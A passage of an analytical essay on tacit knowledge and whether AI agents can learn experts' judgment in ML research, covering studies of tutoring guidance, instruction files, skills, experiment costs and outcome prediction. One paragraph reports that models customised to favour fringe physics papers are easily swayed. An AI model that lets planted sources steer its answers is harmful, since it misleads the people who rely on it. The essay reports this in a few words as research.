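Cho and colleagues conclude that the results reaffirm Polanyi's claim that we know more than we can tell, but the guidance itself suggests a more modest explanation. Its eight steps include acknowledging the student's effort and ending with encouragement, which any tutor could have said. The interview framework mentions encouragement only as one of about ten options under a broader step. For novices, the guidance's significant advantage over the framework was in how caring the replies were, at 0.82 points. The difference in usefulness could easily have been chance. So the experts seem to have left out something they could have stated, or the interviewers buried it in a list of options. In Collins's terms, this is relational knowledge. The format may also explain part of the result, since a novice can follow eight instructions more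 easily than three lists of options.

Cho and colleagues also gave GPT-4o general tips on correcting students, taken from a college's web page for tutors of any subject. Its replies scored about as well overall as they did with the inferred guidance, but 0.40 points lower on usefulness. With a second set of general tips, they scored 0.60 points lower on usefulness. These gaps are probably the study's best evidence that the model had learned something specific about teaching maths.

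The scores should be treated with some caution because GPT-4o wrote the guidance and many of the replies, and also graded the replies. The main results held when Grok, a model from another company, graded them instead. Eight experienced tutors also rated a sample, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.71 overall but only 0.54 for usefulness. The study did not measure whether children learned more.

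### Would this work for machine learning research?

Nobody seems to have made the same comparison with ML researchers, and it would be harder to make than with tutors. Nearly everything a tutor responds to is in four lines of dialogue, but an engineer who restarts a training run is responding to plots, code, the remaining budget and perhaps a colleague's remark at lunch. If the engineer decides to leave the run alone, that decision may not be recorded at all.

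The tutors' decisions were also similar to one another, so a model could find a pattern in 320 of them. A laboratory might face a dozen serious decisions about failing runs in a year, on models with different designs. Anyone who knows the subject can judge a tutor's reply immediately, but whether a rollback was wise may become clear only weeks later, if at all. Without good outcome data, a model would learn the experts' mistakes along with their skill. For example, it might well infer from the first part of Marin's log that good engineers leave out QK-Norm.

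The closest evidence from ML comes from Yan and colleagues, who drew advice from Kaggle competitors' code histories and found that it raised most of Codex's scores. Kaggle suits this method unusually well because competitors save many versions of their code and each version has a score. But Yan and colleagues did not compare the advice with the competitors' own written accounts of their methods, so the result does not show that the histories contained anything the competitors could not have said.

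A laboratory could make the missing comparison with its own records. It would collect each alarm from the past few years, along with the plots and logs the engineer saw, what the engineer decided, and what happened afterwards. One copy of an agent would get rules a model inferred from these cases, and another would get a guide written by the engineers. Both would then advise on cases that neither the rules nor the guide covered. The laboratory would have to include the alarms that engineers ignored, or the agent would learn that every alarm calls for action.

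Richer recordings might pick up habits that experts have never noticed. The New York Times (2026) describes Transfyr, a start-up that films biologists with cameras on their heads and above their benches while they narrate what they do. AI models turn the video into a running description of each action. Transfyr filmed Charlie Low, a technician known for getting experiments to work, as she extracted RNA from cells. Low was letting chemicals react for 120 seconds instead of the prescribed 90, because she started her timer after the reaction had begun. She didn't know she was doing this, and the extra time improved the experiment.

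Even a skilled interviewer could not have found that out. Equivalent recordings are much easier to make in ML, where most of the work already happens on computers that can log every command, edit and plot. But one example does not show how often recordings reveal something useful. Brian Nosek, an expert on replication, suggested to the newspaper that 50 laboratories track half of their experiments this way and see whether those progress differently. Collins was optimistic about the project because molecular biology is a mature field, but doubted that the approach would reveal much in fields where scientists agree on far less. Large training runs may be closer to those fields, given the disagreement over Marin's spikes.

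### Asking the people who know

An agent can also do the interviewing itself. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues built one that finds out what a table of company data means (*Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, 2025). It starts with the table's name, its column headings and the company's organisation chart. It asks an employee a question, revises its description of the table, rates the new draft out of ten, lists what is still missing, and decides whether to keep talking to the same person. If the employee mentions a colleague who may know more, the agent goes to that colleague next.

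The agent recovered all the knowledge about the table in 94.9% of 864 simulations. It could do this without speaking to the only specialist, because some of the specialist's knowledge had spread to other people. The same approach could help with a problem like Marin's cached maths data, where an agent that asked around before the run could have combined facts that different people might have known.

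But we can learn little from this result about tacit knowledge in a stricter sense. The employees in the simulations were language models, and Zuin and colleagues had given them their knowledge as separate facts, one for each column of the table, so these employees could not have a habit like Low's. The agent also began with the list of columns, so it could see which ones it had not asked about. An agent preparing a training run has no such list, and neither did the visitors to the laser laboratories.

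The form of the question probably also matters. An engineer asked how to recognise a harmless spike will tend to offer a maxim such as "it recovers quickly". An agent could instead show the engineer two spikes from old logs, one they waited out and one that made them roll back, and ask what was different. The engineer might then notice a feature that had never come up. An agent can assemble dozens of such pairs in minutes, while an interviewer in the 1980s would have needed days. But people are good at inventing reasons after the fact, so the agent should check any answer against cases it has held back.

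### Instruction files and skills

An agent can use an answer in later tasks only if somebody saves it. Developers now save such knowledge mainly in instruction files and skills. An instruction file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, is kept in a software project, and the agent reads it at the start of every task. A skill is a folder of instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts and worked examples, which the agent opens when it seems relevant. More than 60,000 open-source projects have instruction files, and developers have published about two million skills.

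Instruction files have helped agents little in controlled tests. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four coding agents on 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from lesser-known ones whose developers had written instruction files. Files generated by the agents lowered the success rate by half a percentage point on one set and two points on the other, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The generated files also raised the cost of a task by more than 20%.

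The files did change how the agents worked. When a file mentioned a particular tool for managing software packages, the agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, and almost never when it was not mentioned. They also ran more tests and read more code. But descriptions of how a project was organised did not help them find the relevant files sooner, presumably because they could learn the layout by looking. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only what an agent cannot learn from the project's existing documentation, such as an unusual convention.

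Their experiment probably understates how much a good instruction file can help. Many of the original task descriptions in the lesser-known projects were too vague to test, so the researchers gave a model the correct solutions and told it to rewrite the descriptions in detail without revealing them. The rewrites supplied some of the information that an instruction file might have provided. The tests also checked whether the code worked, so instructions to follow the project's style would not improve the score even if the agent followed them perfectly.

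Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no measurable effect on success, on 17 tasks from three projects. Claude Code solved 53.3% of its tasks without a context file and 55.6% with the project's own file. Codex solved 58.8% without one and 56.9% with the project's own. An experiment this small would miss even a true difference of 30 points more than 40% of the time, so the near-misses are more informative than the averages. In one, the agent wrote a whole optimisation step for a compiler but introduced a bug. In another, it renewed a login token only after the token failed, when the task required renewing it in advance. Khatri attributes failures like these to a lack of engineering skill rather than missing facts about the project.

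One fact did visibly change how an agent worked. A project's file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7, and the average task took 34 minutes instead of 45. There were only five tasks, so this could be luck, but it makes sense that an agent would run tests less often if it knew they were slow. Every ML laboratory has similar facts about which jobs are slow and which machines are unreliable.

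The results for skills are much better. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent program on 87 tasks, from laboratory analysis to office work. Skills that people had selected and checked raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was 28.8 percentage points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, which the models probably knew better. On one task about how a system reuses stored prompt prefixes, success rose from 1.9% to 94.4%.

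The researchers took care to keep solutions out of the skills. But they also rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, which must raise the average gain, so a laboratory should not expect a gain of 17 points from any skill it writes. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) notes that on another benchmark, limited to software projects, skills produced small gains, and some losses where a skill conflicted with the project.

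Li and colleagues also found that the most effective skills contained things an agent could not easily guess, such as scripts with sensible default values, quirks of particular data sources and exact file formats. Compact skills added 19 points, while comprehensive ones added less than one. On 13 tasks, skills lowered the success rate. In the cases examined, the skill typically gave one elaborate method and no guidance on when a simpler one would do. This is the old difficulty with maxims, and a skill's author can partly address it by stating when the advice does not apply.

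An agent also has to pick the right skill. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reused 84 of the same tasks and reports that success dropped substantially as conditions became more realistic. Agents did best when the researchers told them to load the relevant skills, worse when they had to decide for themselves, and worse still when the folder also contained irrelevant skills from a collection of 34,000.

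### Can an agent write its own skills?

If agents could write good skills, laboratories would not need to elicit knowledge from their researchers. When Li and colleagues had three agents write skills before attempting the tasks, the agents' success rates were 8 to 12 percentage points lower than with no skills. Part of the reason was that the agents sometimes failed to open the skills they had written, and writing them took effort away from the task. Some of the skills also contained errors stated with confidence. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports that, on a different benchmark, skills created by agents did help, though less than skills written by people.

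Models write better guidance when they have something to work from. *RESOURCE2SKILL* (2026) used a program to turn human-made materials into skills, and average scores rose from 45.0% to 56.8%, with gains in all 28 combinations of model and subject. The notes in PRAXIS, which came from practice with feedback, also raised success rates. Cho and colleagues' guidance improved only when the model had read real exchanges. Gloaguen and colleagues' generated files, which summarised code that the agent could read anyway, did not help. These studies used different tasks and measures, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that who writes a skill matters less than whether it contains information the agent did not already have. That information has to come from people, their records or experiments.

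### Trial and error

Of these sources, only experiments can supply what no expert knows. Even a skilled interviewer could not have learned the cause of Marin's spikes from the people the team consulted. But experiments take time and compute, and how much they take depends on the number of possibilities and what each test requires.

Here is an illustrative example with invented figures. A training run has a fault with eight possible causes. Exactly one is right, and all are equally likely. The agent applies the repair for one cause, trains for long enough to see whether the fault goes away, and moves on to the next until it finds the right one. It may need anything from one test to eight, and the expected number is

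(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8) / 8 = 4.5

If the fault shows up in a $200 proxy run, the search will cost 4.5 × $200 = $900 on average. Few laboratories would interrupt a senior engineer to save that much. The same search will cost $9 million if the fault shows up only in a $2 million full run.

Suppose an engineer can rule out four of the causes at a glance. The expected number of tests then falls to 2.5. The same knowledge saves $400 in the small case and $4 million in the large one. So an agent that lacks an expert's feel for likely causes can make up for it with extra tests when tests are cheap, but hardly at all when each test is a full run.

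Testing only on proxy runs fails when a fault appears only at scale, as Marin's did, because the proxy runs don't have the fault. The agent could spend $1,600 testing all eight repairs and not rule out a single cause, since the proxy run would stay healthy every time. Cheaper proxy runs would have the same problem.

An agent can reduce the cost by starting each test from a checkpoint saved shortly before the trouble began. If a test then needs only 5% of a full run, it costs $100,000, and the expected cost of the search falls to $450,000. But a repair can pass a short test and still fail later, as one of Marin's did. If the repairs do not interfere with each other, the agent can also try four at once, see whether the fault disappears, and keep halving the list. That takes three tests for eight causes, or $6 million at full scale. Running all eight tests at the same time would save weeks but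 cost $16 million.

Where possible, it is better to provoke the fault in a small model. Wortsman and colleagues did this for one kind of instability by raising the learning rate far above its normal value. This approach makes the $200 test possible again. But someone has to guess which condition will cause the fault, and a small model that fails for a different reason will suggest the wrong repair.

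The example is also generous in giving the agent a complete list of causes. An agent that had listed eight problems with the optimiser would never have found Marin's faulty shuffle. If there is one chance in five that the true cause is missing from the list, and the agent has no way of knowing this, the expected number of tests rises to

0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 8 = 5.2

At full scale that is $10.4 million, and in one case out of five the agent spends $16 million without finding the cause. An experienced colleague who asks "have you looked at the data order?" could save most of that money, even if they couldn't explain why they thought of it.

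## Can a language model share what a research community knows?

The colleague who asks about the data order has probably heard other people's stories of runs that failed that way. Collins thinks researchers pick up more than useful tips from such talk; they also learn which results to trust, which problems are worth their time and when a finding is finished. He counts these judgments as collective tacit knowledge, which people acquire only by taking part in a community's life. If he is right, an agent could have every file, skill and instruction a laboratory can give it and still lack this knowledge.

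The judgments matter most in new research. As Collins and Evans explain in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, when novel experiments give conflicting results, scientists can decide between them only by judging which experimenters are competent. The Glasgow group could judge Checkhov by watching him work, but an agent with only the papers would have seen that one group reported a high value and several others failed to get it.

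### From expert systems to language models

Collins has made versions of this argument about three generations of AI. Chuma and colleagues summarise him as arguing in 1990 that expert systems cannot hold knowledge embedded in social practice, and in 2018 that deep learning is good at recognising patterns in past cases but does not acquire social understanding. His position has since shifted a little. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) accept that neural networks come much closer than earlier programs to being embedded in human societies, but object that the models receive the wrong part of a society's language.

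On one account, scientific knowledge moves from talk to text. A new idea starts in conversation among a few people who know each other, and only some of it reaches preprints and journals. For example, builders of the TEA laser copied the raised capacitor from each other before it was widely understood in terms of inductance. A model trained on text learns only what has been written down. Researchers keep producing knowledge that hasn't been, so the model never has everything they know.

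Collins and Thorne support this with a variant of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three boxes, one holding a car and two holding goats. The host opens another box to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching raises the chance of winning the car from 1/3 to 2/3. In April 2025 Collins and Thorne asked 20 language models what the contestant should do if the game took place after an apocalypse. All 20 recommended switching. In the ten human answers they kept, everyone considered that a survivor might prefer the goat.

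The contrast is striking, but those models are now old, and hardly any later success could count against the argument. Collins and Thorne expect models to solve the puzzle within a year or two because people will have written about it. That explanation does not apply to problems whose solutions nobody had written down. Chuma and colleagues report that one system, AlphaProof Nexus, solved 9 of 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and proved 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences. So language models do not always fail when a question is new.

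Collins and Thorne accept a role for machines in what they call hypernormal science, where researchers agree so completely on methods that progress consists of solving set puzzles. Mathematics comes close to this when a program checks every proof, but training large models does not, because experienced people looked at Marin's loss curve and reached opposite conclusions.

### A paper that physicists chose to ignore

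A 2014 study by Collins better supports the argument. He sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper claiming that the standard type of detector could not work. A physics professor had written it, and one respondent called it "professionally done", but the physicists recognised it as fringe science and ignored it.

Collins drew eight reasons from the physicists' answers and his own knowledge of the field. The physicists had never heard of the journal, the author or any similar article by the author, and the author had achieved little. The paper and the journal kept citing the same few people. The style was wrong in ways that were hard to specify, and the paper resembled many earlier attacks on relativity, which physicists consider a closed subject. Collins himself added that the physicists' training had directed their attention elsewhere.

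Collins and Thorne conclude that these criteria are almost entirely tacit and that physicists learn them by talking in small, closed groups that language models cannot join. But the physicists gave seven of the eight reasons when asked, so they could evidently put those reasons into words. An agent could check several of the reasons in a publication database. Taber raised a more general version of this objection. If people can detect the cues to what is appropriate in a social situation, someone could in principle write those cues down and program them into a machine.

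The weight each cue deserves is harder to write down. Collins and Thorne point out that nobody knows where to set a limit on self-citation, and their own article cites Collins a great deal. Physicists also can't dismiss everything odd. Some respondents mentioned the risk of missing an unknown Einstein, and the field gave a hearing to Joe Weber's claim that one kind of detector was far more sensitive than anyone had believed. The study did not test whether a language model would have judged the fringe paper differently.

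In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) customised some models to prioritise selected fringe physics papers and compared their answers with those of experts. They report that such papers easily influence models, which is a risk for an agent that reads whatever its search returns. But because the researchers chose which papers the models should favour, the result is only weak evidence of which papers a model would rely on by itself.

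### Learning a field by talking

Collins, a sociologist, has spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists. He acquired *interactional expertise*, the ability to discuss a specialism as its members do without being able to practise it. This expertise comes from conversation, so a machine that handles language well might also learn to follow physicists' judgments, even though it has never worked with their equipment.

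Collins and Thorne can imagine placing a language model in a group of physicists to pick up understanding from their talk, as Collins did. They think that, like Collins, it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics before entering the specialism. People move from a broad education to a narrow group in a structured way, while models take in text haphazardly. This seems more like a design choice than a fixed limit, because developers can control the order of a model's training text. Marin's team, for example, saved better text for the cooldown.

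An agent in an ML laboratory is in nearly the opposite position to Collins. It does much of the practical work, such as writing code and starting and repairing runs, but it may hear little of the conversation around that work. It could become very competent at experiments without knowing which published results the laboratory's researchers have stopped believing.

### Tacit knowledge inside a network

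Céline Budding, a philosopher, defends the view that language models can have tacit knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, uses a definition by Martin Davies, for whom tacit knowledge of a rule is more than behaving as if one followed it but less than having it written down inside. Davies set three conditions:

- *Semantic description*: the system's inputs and outputs mean something.
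- *Causal systematicity*: when several inputs and outputs share a pattern, a single mechanism inside the system produces them all.
- *Syntactic structure*: the inputs that belong to the pattern share a property that sets off this mechanism.

Suppose a network answers "Paris" to ten different questions about where the Eiffel Tower is. It meets the second condition if one internal component supplies all ten answers, but not if it has memorised each answer separately. If there is such a component, changing it should change every answer.

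Davies thought neural networks failed the third condition, because a network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the inputs share no identical property. Budding argues that they don't need one. Words with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together, and in Budding's view that is enough to send related inputs through the same mechanism.

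Budding's evidence is an experiment by Meng and other researchers on GPT-J, an early language model. They altered the part of the network that seemed to store a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The model then gave the new location even when the question was reworded, and its answers about other subjects mostly stayed the same. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to spread or affected unrelated facts, and a later study found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the method may not find where a fact is stored.

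Another weakness of the argument is that Budding uses the same evidence, the spread of an edit to reworded questions, to support both the single mechanism and the weakened third condition, so the third condition adds little. Even if the argument succeeds, it does not contradict Collins and Thorne. The location of the Eiffel Tower is printed in guidebooks and is tacit only in how the network stores it, whereas Collins is concerned with knowledge that was never written down.

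Davies's test could still be useful for research judgments. If a model rates results from a single training run as unreliable, researchers could look for the mechanism responsible, alter it and see whether the model's ratings change across many papers. Such a change would establish that the model applies a general standard. The researchers would have to find out separately whether other researchers share that standard.

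### A preference that disappears on inspection

Chuma and colleagues treat tacit knowing as a way of running a memory. They call knowledge *contingently tacit* if a new question would bring it out, as Collins's question brought out the physicists' reasons. They call it *regime-bound* if the system can state it only by running in a different way, which destroys the knowledge.

They illustrate this with a computer memory that stores which scholars taught which. A search follows chains of teachers and students and gives each chain a confidence score, the product of the confidence at each step:

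C = c₁ · c₂ · … · cₙ

Different records sometimes collide in storage. If the memory doesn't repair these collisions, c is about 0.997 at each step, so a chain of 10 steps scores about 0.970 and a chain of 20 about 0.942. The search therefore ranks direct lines of descent higher, although nobody wrote a rule to do so. If the memory repairs every collision so that people can inspect each step exactly, every c becomes 1, all chains score the same, and Leibniz falls from second to twentieth in the ranking of scholars.

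The algebra is correct, but the loss seems easy to reverse. An engineer could repair every collision and add a written rule that subtracts a little from the score for each extra step. The authors accept that people can state the preference as a law about the system, so the example concerns what a system can report about itself, not what anyone can write down. Two of the four authors work for Shuhari System, which sells hardware based on this design. All four agree with Collins about community judgment. In their account, the view that mathematicians ought to rank highly comes from historians and mathematicians, and the memory does not contain it.

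### How much of a field's taste fits in written criteria?

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2.8 million texts with records of how communities had received them, including papers that conferences accepted, code that projects adopted and stories that readers voted for. They built three models for each of 42 prediction tasks. The first used only checks that a program can run. The second also used a language model's scores on written criteria, such as whether a paper compares its method with suitable alternatives. The third learned directly from the texts and the communities' decisions.

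They measured how often each model ranked a preferred text above another, where guessing gives 0.5. The share of the predictable preference that written criteria capture is then

share = (score with written criteria − 0.5) / (score of the full model − 0.5)

Written criteria captured 57% of what the full model could predict about readers' votes on stories, with scores of 0.665 for the criteria and 0.792 for the full model. For academic papers, the criteria captured 64% of what the full model could predict about prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. When the two models disagreed about which paper was likely to be cited most, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the one using written criteria.

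The researchers tried hard to close the gap by searching for more criteria, improving their wording and using stronger judges, but it remained. They decline to call it tacit knowledge because they have only ruled out other explanations. The gap also tended to be wider when more people took part in the judgment, which they connect with Collins's collective knowledge. This pattern fits awkwardly with Collins and Thorne's view that the unwritten standards are held by small expert groups, because choices by expert panels were the easiest to capture in words and votes by large communities were the hardest.

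The more important point for delegation is that a model with 8 billion parameters learned what the criteria missed from texts and decisions alone. A rubric may therefore be a poor way to pass on a community's standards even when a model can learn them from examples.

What a language model learns about a community's judgment depends on which decisions it is trained on. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model that learns to pick the more cited of two papers, and *ReviewGuard* (2026) describes a reviewer trained to give ratings that match later citations. Citations measure attention, which is not the same as quality. Spangher and colleagues found only weak agreement between the criteria that predict citations and those that predict prizes.

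Judging finished papers also differs from choosing what to work on. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) state their conclusion in their title, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They invited scientists who had written 121,640 preprints, none in ML, to assess ideas that a language model had derived from their papers. The 6,749 who took part were fewer than 6% of those invited, though Bao and Wu's team describes them as representative.

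### Predicting which ideas will work

Predicting an experiment's result is a better test of judgment than predicting its reception, because the answer does not depend on anyone's opinion. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers and asked language models which idea had done better on a set of benchmarks. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, was right about half the time. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, and with a tool that searched older papers, it was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs. Training it on its own written reasoning as well as the answers did not improve its predictions.

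The researchers also gave 45 pairs on language processing to 25 experts, with five experts judging each pair. The experts' majority verdict was right 48.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the trained system. This is weak evidence that the system has better judgment than researchers in general, because the difference is seven pairs and the experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair. Individual experts matched their group's majority 75% of the time, which is close to the 69% expected if all five had tossed coins. This suggests that the experts shared little knowledge about this task that a model could lack.

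Newer models predict experimental results fairly well without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose 288 changes to solutions for eight Kaggle competitions, ran them, and asked five models to predict each new score. Claude Opus 5.5, the best, predicted the right direction for 82% of the changes, and its predictions shared about half of their variation with the results (R² = 0.49). Kimi K3, the weakest, reached 69% and 0.13. All five underestimated large effects. The researchers had asked for half of the changes to make the score worse, which probably made the direction easier to predict than it would be for a laboratory's real attempts at improvement.

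These models knew the task and the code but had no history of similar experiments. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of adding such a history. Using 2,653 records of real experiments from nine research set-ups, they had Claude Opus 5 rank untried changes by likely benefit, with and without records from the same set-up. In the table, 1 means the predicted order was exactly right and 0 means it was unrelated to the true order.

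| Research set-up | Past experiments supplied | Without records | With records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small OLMo 3 model | 320 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Training a diffusion language model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Teaching a small model maths from a larger one | 180 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning for code | 34 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Speeding up a finished model | 457 | 0.54 | 0.88 |

The researchers compared 13 models on the OLMo set-up, and the weakest model with records outscored the strongest without them. Raising the model's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest improved the score only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest setting raised it to 0.89.

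Records from other set-ups also helped, but less, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73 across five set-ups. They can also lead to wrong predictions. Switching to a version of the Muon optimiser had usually helped in other set-ups, so a simple statistical method predicted that it would help a model called Nanochat. The switch made Nanochat worse because Nanochat already used Muon. Claude Opus 5 predicted the loss almost exactly without any records, presumably from the description of the set-up.

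A newcomer might well say that a colleague who could rank experiments this accurately had a feel for the system. In these set-ups, much of that feel is knowing what happened in earlier experiments, which is relational knowledge that a laboratory can hand over as a file. The file has to include failed experiments, which researchers often don't keep records of.

### What a seat in the laboratory would add

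Experiment records do not contain the talk that Collins and Thorne consider decisive. Some of that talk is already available to a company's agents. Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages as continuing a conversation between people who have met, and Anthropic has used its internal Slack messages to list its own research tasks. Meeting transcripts would add discussions in which people say that a result looks too good or a line of work is not making progress.

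Collins and Thorne think that adding speech to language models' training data has potential but would be dangerous, because science depends on keeping the conversation within groups of experts, and nobody could police that much talk. This worry applies more to recordings of the general public than to recordings of one laboratory's meetings, because the laboratory chooses who attends.

An agent can read transcripts of a group's conversations, but an apprentice also learns from being corrected. If an agent proposes an experiment and three colleagues explain why nobody would believe the result, it learns something it might not find in a hundred hours of recordings. People already intervene to correct agents working in laboratories, but later copies of an agent benefit only if someone saves the corrections or trains the model on them.

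A laboratory could measure what an agent gains from access to its chat and meeting transcripts. It would choose 50 of its own recent results that nobody had yet tried to repeat, and ask two copies of the agent to rank them by how likely they were to hold up. Both copies would have the papers, code and experiment records, and one would also have the transcripts up to the date of the ranking. The laboratory would then compare both rankings with its researchers' own ranking and with what happened when people repeated the work. If the transcripts brought the agent's ranking closer to the researchers' but no closer to the outcomes, the agent would have picked up the group's opinions without getting better at judging results.

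Judgments can be compared with outcomes only when a later experiment can settle them. Whether a problem matters, or a finding is finished, depends at least partly on what the research community accepts. An agent can learn from past decisions to predict what the community will accept, but when researchers change their minds, it will need to learn from new ones.
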